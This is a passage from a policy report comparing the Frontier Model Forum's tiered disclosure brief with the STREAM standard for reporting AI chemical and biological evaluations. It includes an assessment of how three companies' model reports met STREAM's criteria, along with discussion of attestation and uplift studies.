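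Some of the same companies are considering other arrangements. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies plan to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, describes reported negotiations over a legally binding agreement for OpenAI and Anthropic to test each other's models. Each company could then check the other's claims without relying on what the other chose to disclose. But the tests would cover only commercially available models, so they would come too late to inform decisions about whether to release them.

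## How did outside researchers respond, and what do published reports disclose?

The brief seems to have drawn no press coverage and no published critique from outside researchers. The fullest response came five months later, in August 2025, in STREAM, a standard by McCaslin and colleagues for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. STREAM cites the brief three times, each time about the risks of disclosure, and never discusses the tiers.

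McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies when writing STREAM. Most of the group work at METR or SecureBio, which both test AI models, at the research institute GovAI, or at Stanford. They want more openness than the Forum on some points, but they considered the danger of publishing too much. They asked biosecurity experts and people familiar with the companies' testing to flag anything too sensitive to publish, and changed or removed those criteria before settling on the final 28.

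For each criterion, a report earns one point for full compliance, half a point for meeting a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion that applies. The grades measure the reporting, not the quality of the test, so a developer could get full marks for a badly designed test if its report gave readers enough detail to see the flaws.

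### Third-party attestation

McCaslin and colleagues recommend third-party attestation for details too sensitive to publish. The developer gives the details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and includes a statement from that body in its report. A developer that does this loses no marks for leaving the details out.

Suppose Plover's developer doesn't want to publish the prompts it used to attack the model's safeguards. It could show them to a government institute, which could then state publicly that it had read the prompts and considered them a serious attempt. The public would then know that someone outside the company had checked them. Under the Forum's tiers, the developer could show the institute the prompts without the public hearing about it.

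McCaslin and colleagues don't specify whether the independent body must state that it tested the prompts and found them adequate, or only that it received them, which would be a much weaker attestation. They also don't explain who should pay the body, and their reporting template has no space for its statement. An attestation's value depends on the body that gives it, and a developer could choose a sympathetic reviewer and ask it a narrow question.

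The standard includes a good example of how to mention tests that a developer can't describe. In a sample text for an invented model, the developer reports that it assessed 12 threat scenarios whose details are too hazardous to publish, and that six government biosecurity experts reviewed its methods and confirmed its risk rating. Readers would at least know that the 12 assessments exist, a fact the Forum doesn't require developers to reveal.

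### Where STREAM and the brief differ

| Item | The Forum's brief | STREAM |
|---|---|---|
| Example questions | One public example per benchmark, without hazardous details | The same, plus a sample answer and a note on whether the question is typical |
| Threat models | Full version for trusted networks, or mostly private if the threat is very severe | Public outline of the attacker, the type of threat and the AI abilities that would help |
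| Elicitation | Details for trusted networks | Public, except for sensitive details |
| Interpretation of results | Risk level public, detailed reasoning for trusted networks | Conclusions and the reasoning behind them public |
| Uplift studies | Results and participants public, methods restricted | Preliminary advice to publish as much of the design as is safe |

McCaslin and colleagues nearly agree with the brief on example questions, and they cite it in support of removing hazardous details. They also want developers to report how typical the example is, because a developer could otherwise choose an unusually easy or alarming question. In their sample text, a fictional developer places its example in the 54th percentile for difficulty.

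The Forum's position on threat models is closer to that of McCaslin and colleagues than it appears. Their sample outline describes a small group with about $15,000, and at most an undergraduate science degree, trying to make a dangerous agent. The developer assumes that specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier for such a group. The Forum doesn't define a "fully specified" threat model, but this outline leaves out most of what an attacker would need to know. The Forum's published threshold for biological risk also concerns people with limited scientific expertise, so the Forum evidently considers some of this information safe to publish.

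McCaslin and colleagues agree with the experts who wanted elicitation methods made public. They also want a developer that fine-tuned its model to describe the data, while the Forum keeps the specific training data in Tier 3. These positions are compatible if the description is general enough, such as "We used 3,000 questions written by biologists," which doesn't reveal any of the questions.

The sharpest conflict is over how much interpretation to make public. The Frontier Model Forum reserves the "risk interpretation of evaluation results" for trusted networks, although it allows developers to share some of it publicly at a high level. McCaslin and colleagues want a public report to explain how much each test contributed to the conclusion and what evidence would have changed it. They also want it to state how long the safety team had to study the results before release and whether there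 were notable disagreements about them.

In their sample text, a developer lists five conditions and explains that its model would have received a higher risk rating if it had met at least three. One condition is that the model raises beginners' success rate by at least 30 percentage points, and another is that it beats the average expert on two or more benchmarks. An attacker would learn nothing about how to carry out an attack from this list, or from reading that the safety team had two weeks to study the results and that three of its eight core members disagreed with the rating.

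The Forum has a stronger case for withholding step-by-step arguments that connect a harmless proxy test to a dangerous task. But the category that includes these arguments also covers a lot of harmless information, and a cautious company could withhold all of it and still follow the brief.

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to predict how much better people will get at using the model over the next three to six months, and when a later model might cross a danger threshold. Publishing these forecasts could attract people who want to cause harm, but it would also give others time to prepare, for example by tightening controls on laboratory supplies. The added risk seems small, since a developer that follows the brief would normally publish the higher risk level anyway once the later model crosses the threshold.

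### What three model reports disclosed

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues assessed the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard that all three researchers had helped to write. For most tests, two of them graded the reporting independently, and then all three settled any disagreements. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finalising them.

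The three companies, all Forum members, published these reports between April and June 2025, after the brief but before STREAM. The comparison is therefore also a check on whether the Forum's members followed their own guidelines, but only a rough one, because the first report came out just four weeks after the brief.

Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Reed and colleagues first scored the companies' three reports together, using whichever report best met each criterion. Combined, the reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria and fully met eight.

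Reporting on individual tests was much weaker. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

The companies also left out different information. For the Virology Capabilities Test, Google published confidence intervals but no expert scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. Each could have improved its report by including both.

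No report met the remaining seven criteria. Reed and colleagues highlight three of them: example questions, full details of elicitation, and the evidence that would have changed the conclusion about the model.

The Forum's brief places elicitation details in Tier 2, which can explain why they are missing. The missing examples are harder to explain, because they belong in Tier 1. OpenAI had already published a redacted example in a 2024 study. Some of the tests came from LAB-Bench, which is public, so an example from it would have revealed very little.

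Reed and colleagues suggest that the companies may have worried about security or about test questions leaking into training data, or may not have thought to include an example. They point out that a single question poses much less risk of a leak than a whole benchmark.

A result can be almost meaningless if the report leaves out an example question. Anthropic's report included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but described their contents only in general terms. Without even one redacted question, readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or make a plan, which are very different abilities.

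In its report, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. One of these comparisons is unfair to the experts, who took a harder version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Even so, comparing a model with experts is much more informative about risk than comparing it with its predecessors. The Forum asks for human scores when people take part in an evaluation, so it is unclear whether this request applied to Google's report. Under STREAM, Google would have had to include a human baseline or explain why it had none.

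Anthropic published more than the Forum asked for by giving a threshold for each benchmark. These thresholds are arguably part of the risk interpretation that the Forum reserves for trusted networks. The members' reports therefore disclosed more than the tiers call for in some respects and less in others.

Reed and colleagues would have accepted an attestation in place of details that a company withheld as sensitive. No report met the elicitation criterion, so none can have included an adequate attestation on elicitation. Several developers were already sharing many details of their evaluations with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes. Sharing those details is the difficult part of attestation, but the developers still had to ask those bodies for a public statement.

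Three reports are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues chose them because they were among the most detailed at the time. Some other companies had published no report for their leading models. The three reports are also more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

### Uplift studies

The comparison covered only benchmarks, so it can't show how companies report uplift studies. McCaslin and colleagues don't grade uplift studies either, but they interviewed people who had run such studies and give preliminary advice in an appendix. They recommend that researchers publish how they chose the task and recruited participants, what training in AI use the participants received, and whether the model's safeguards were on.

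Active Site's laboratory trial, published in February 2026, shows why these details matter. Four of the 77 beginners with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). By a rough calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points lower with AI to six points higher. The result is therefore consistent with AI making no difference and even with AI nearly doubling the completion rate.

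The Forum places the headline result and the study's statistical limitations in Tier 1, so a reader could make this calculation under its guidelines. But the reader would also need to know how the researchers ran the trial. The people whom McCaslin and colleagues interviewed described several ways in which an uplift study can go wrong:

- Participants with AI may use it less than the researchers expect. Some don't realise that they can upload photographs of their experiments and ask what went wrong.
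- Participants in the internet group may use a chatbot at home in the evening.
- In a shared laboratory, one person may contaminate equipment and ruin the next person's work.

The first two problems could hide a real benefit from AI, and the third could distort the result in either direction. Researchers can reveal how they dealt with all three without helping an attacker. The choice of laboratory tasks is more sensitive because it may show which steps experts consider the most important obstacles. Publishing how the researchers ran the trial and withholding the hazardous parts of the task would make more sense than restricting all the methods.

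Active Site's trial may be the laboratory uplift study that the Forum co-funded with Sentinel Bio. If so, the Forum helped pay for one of the most informative public results on the subject.

### Later proposals and the status of the brief

More recent proposals deal with outside evaluators, who examine a model themselves instead of relying on the developer's account. SecureBio has published principles that it follows in every model assessment. They expand on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio has assessed several models before their release, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

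*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, sets out four levels of public disclosure for a review by outside evaluators: nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary report, or a detailed report. Disclosing only that the review took place may make developers more willing to take part, but the public doesn't learn what the evaluators found or whether the developer fixed any problems. These levels apply to a whole review, whereas the Forum sorts individual pieces of information. The Forum's tiers could guide what goes into a summary or detailed report.

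The Frontier Model Forum had not revised the tiers by September 2026, but it had continued to work on biological risk. It published a brief on safeguards against misuse in July 2025 and another on AI agents and biological tools in July 2026.
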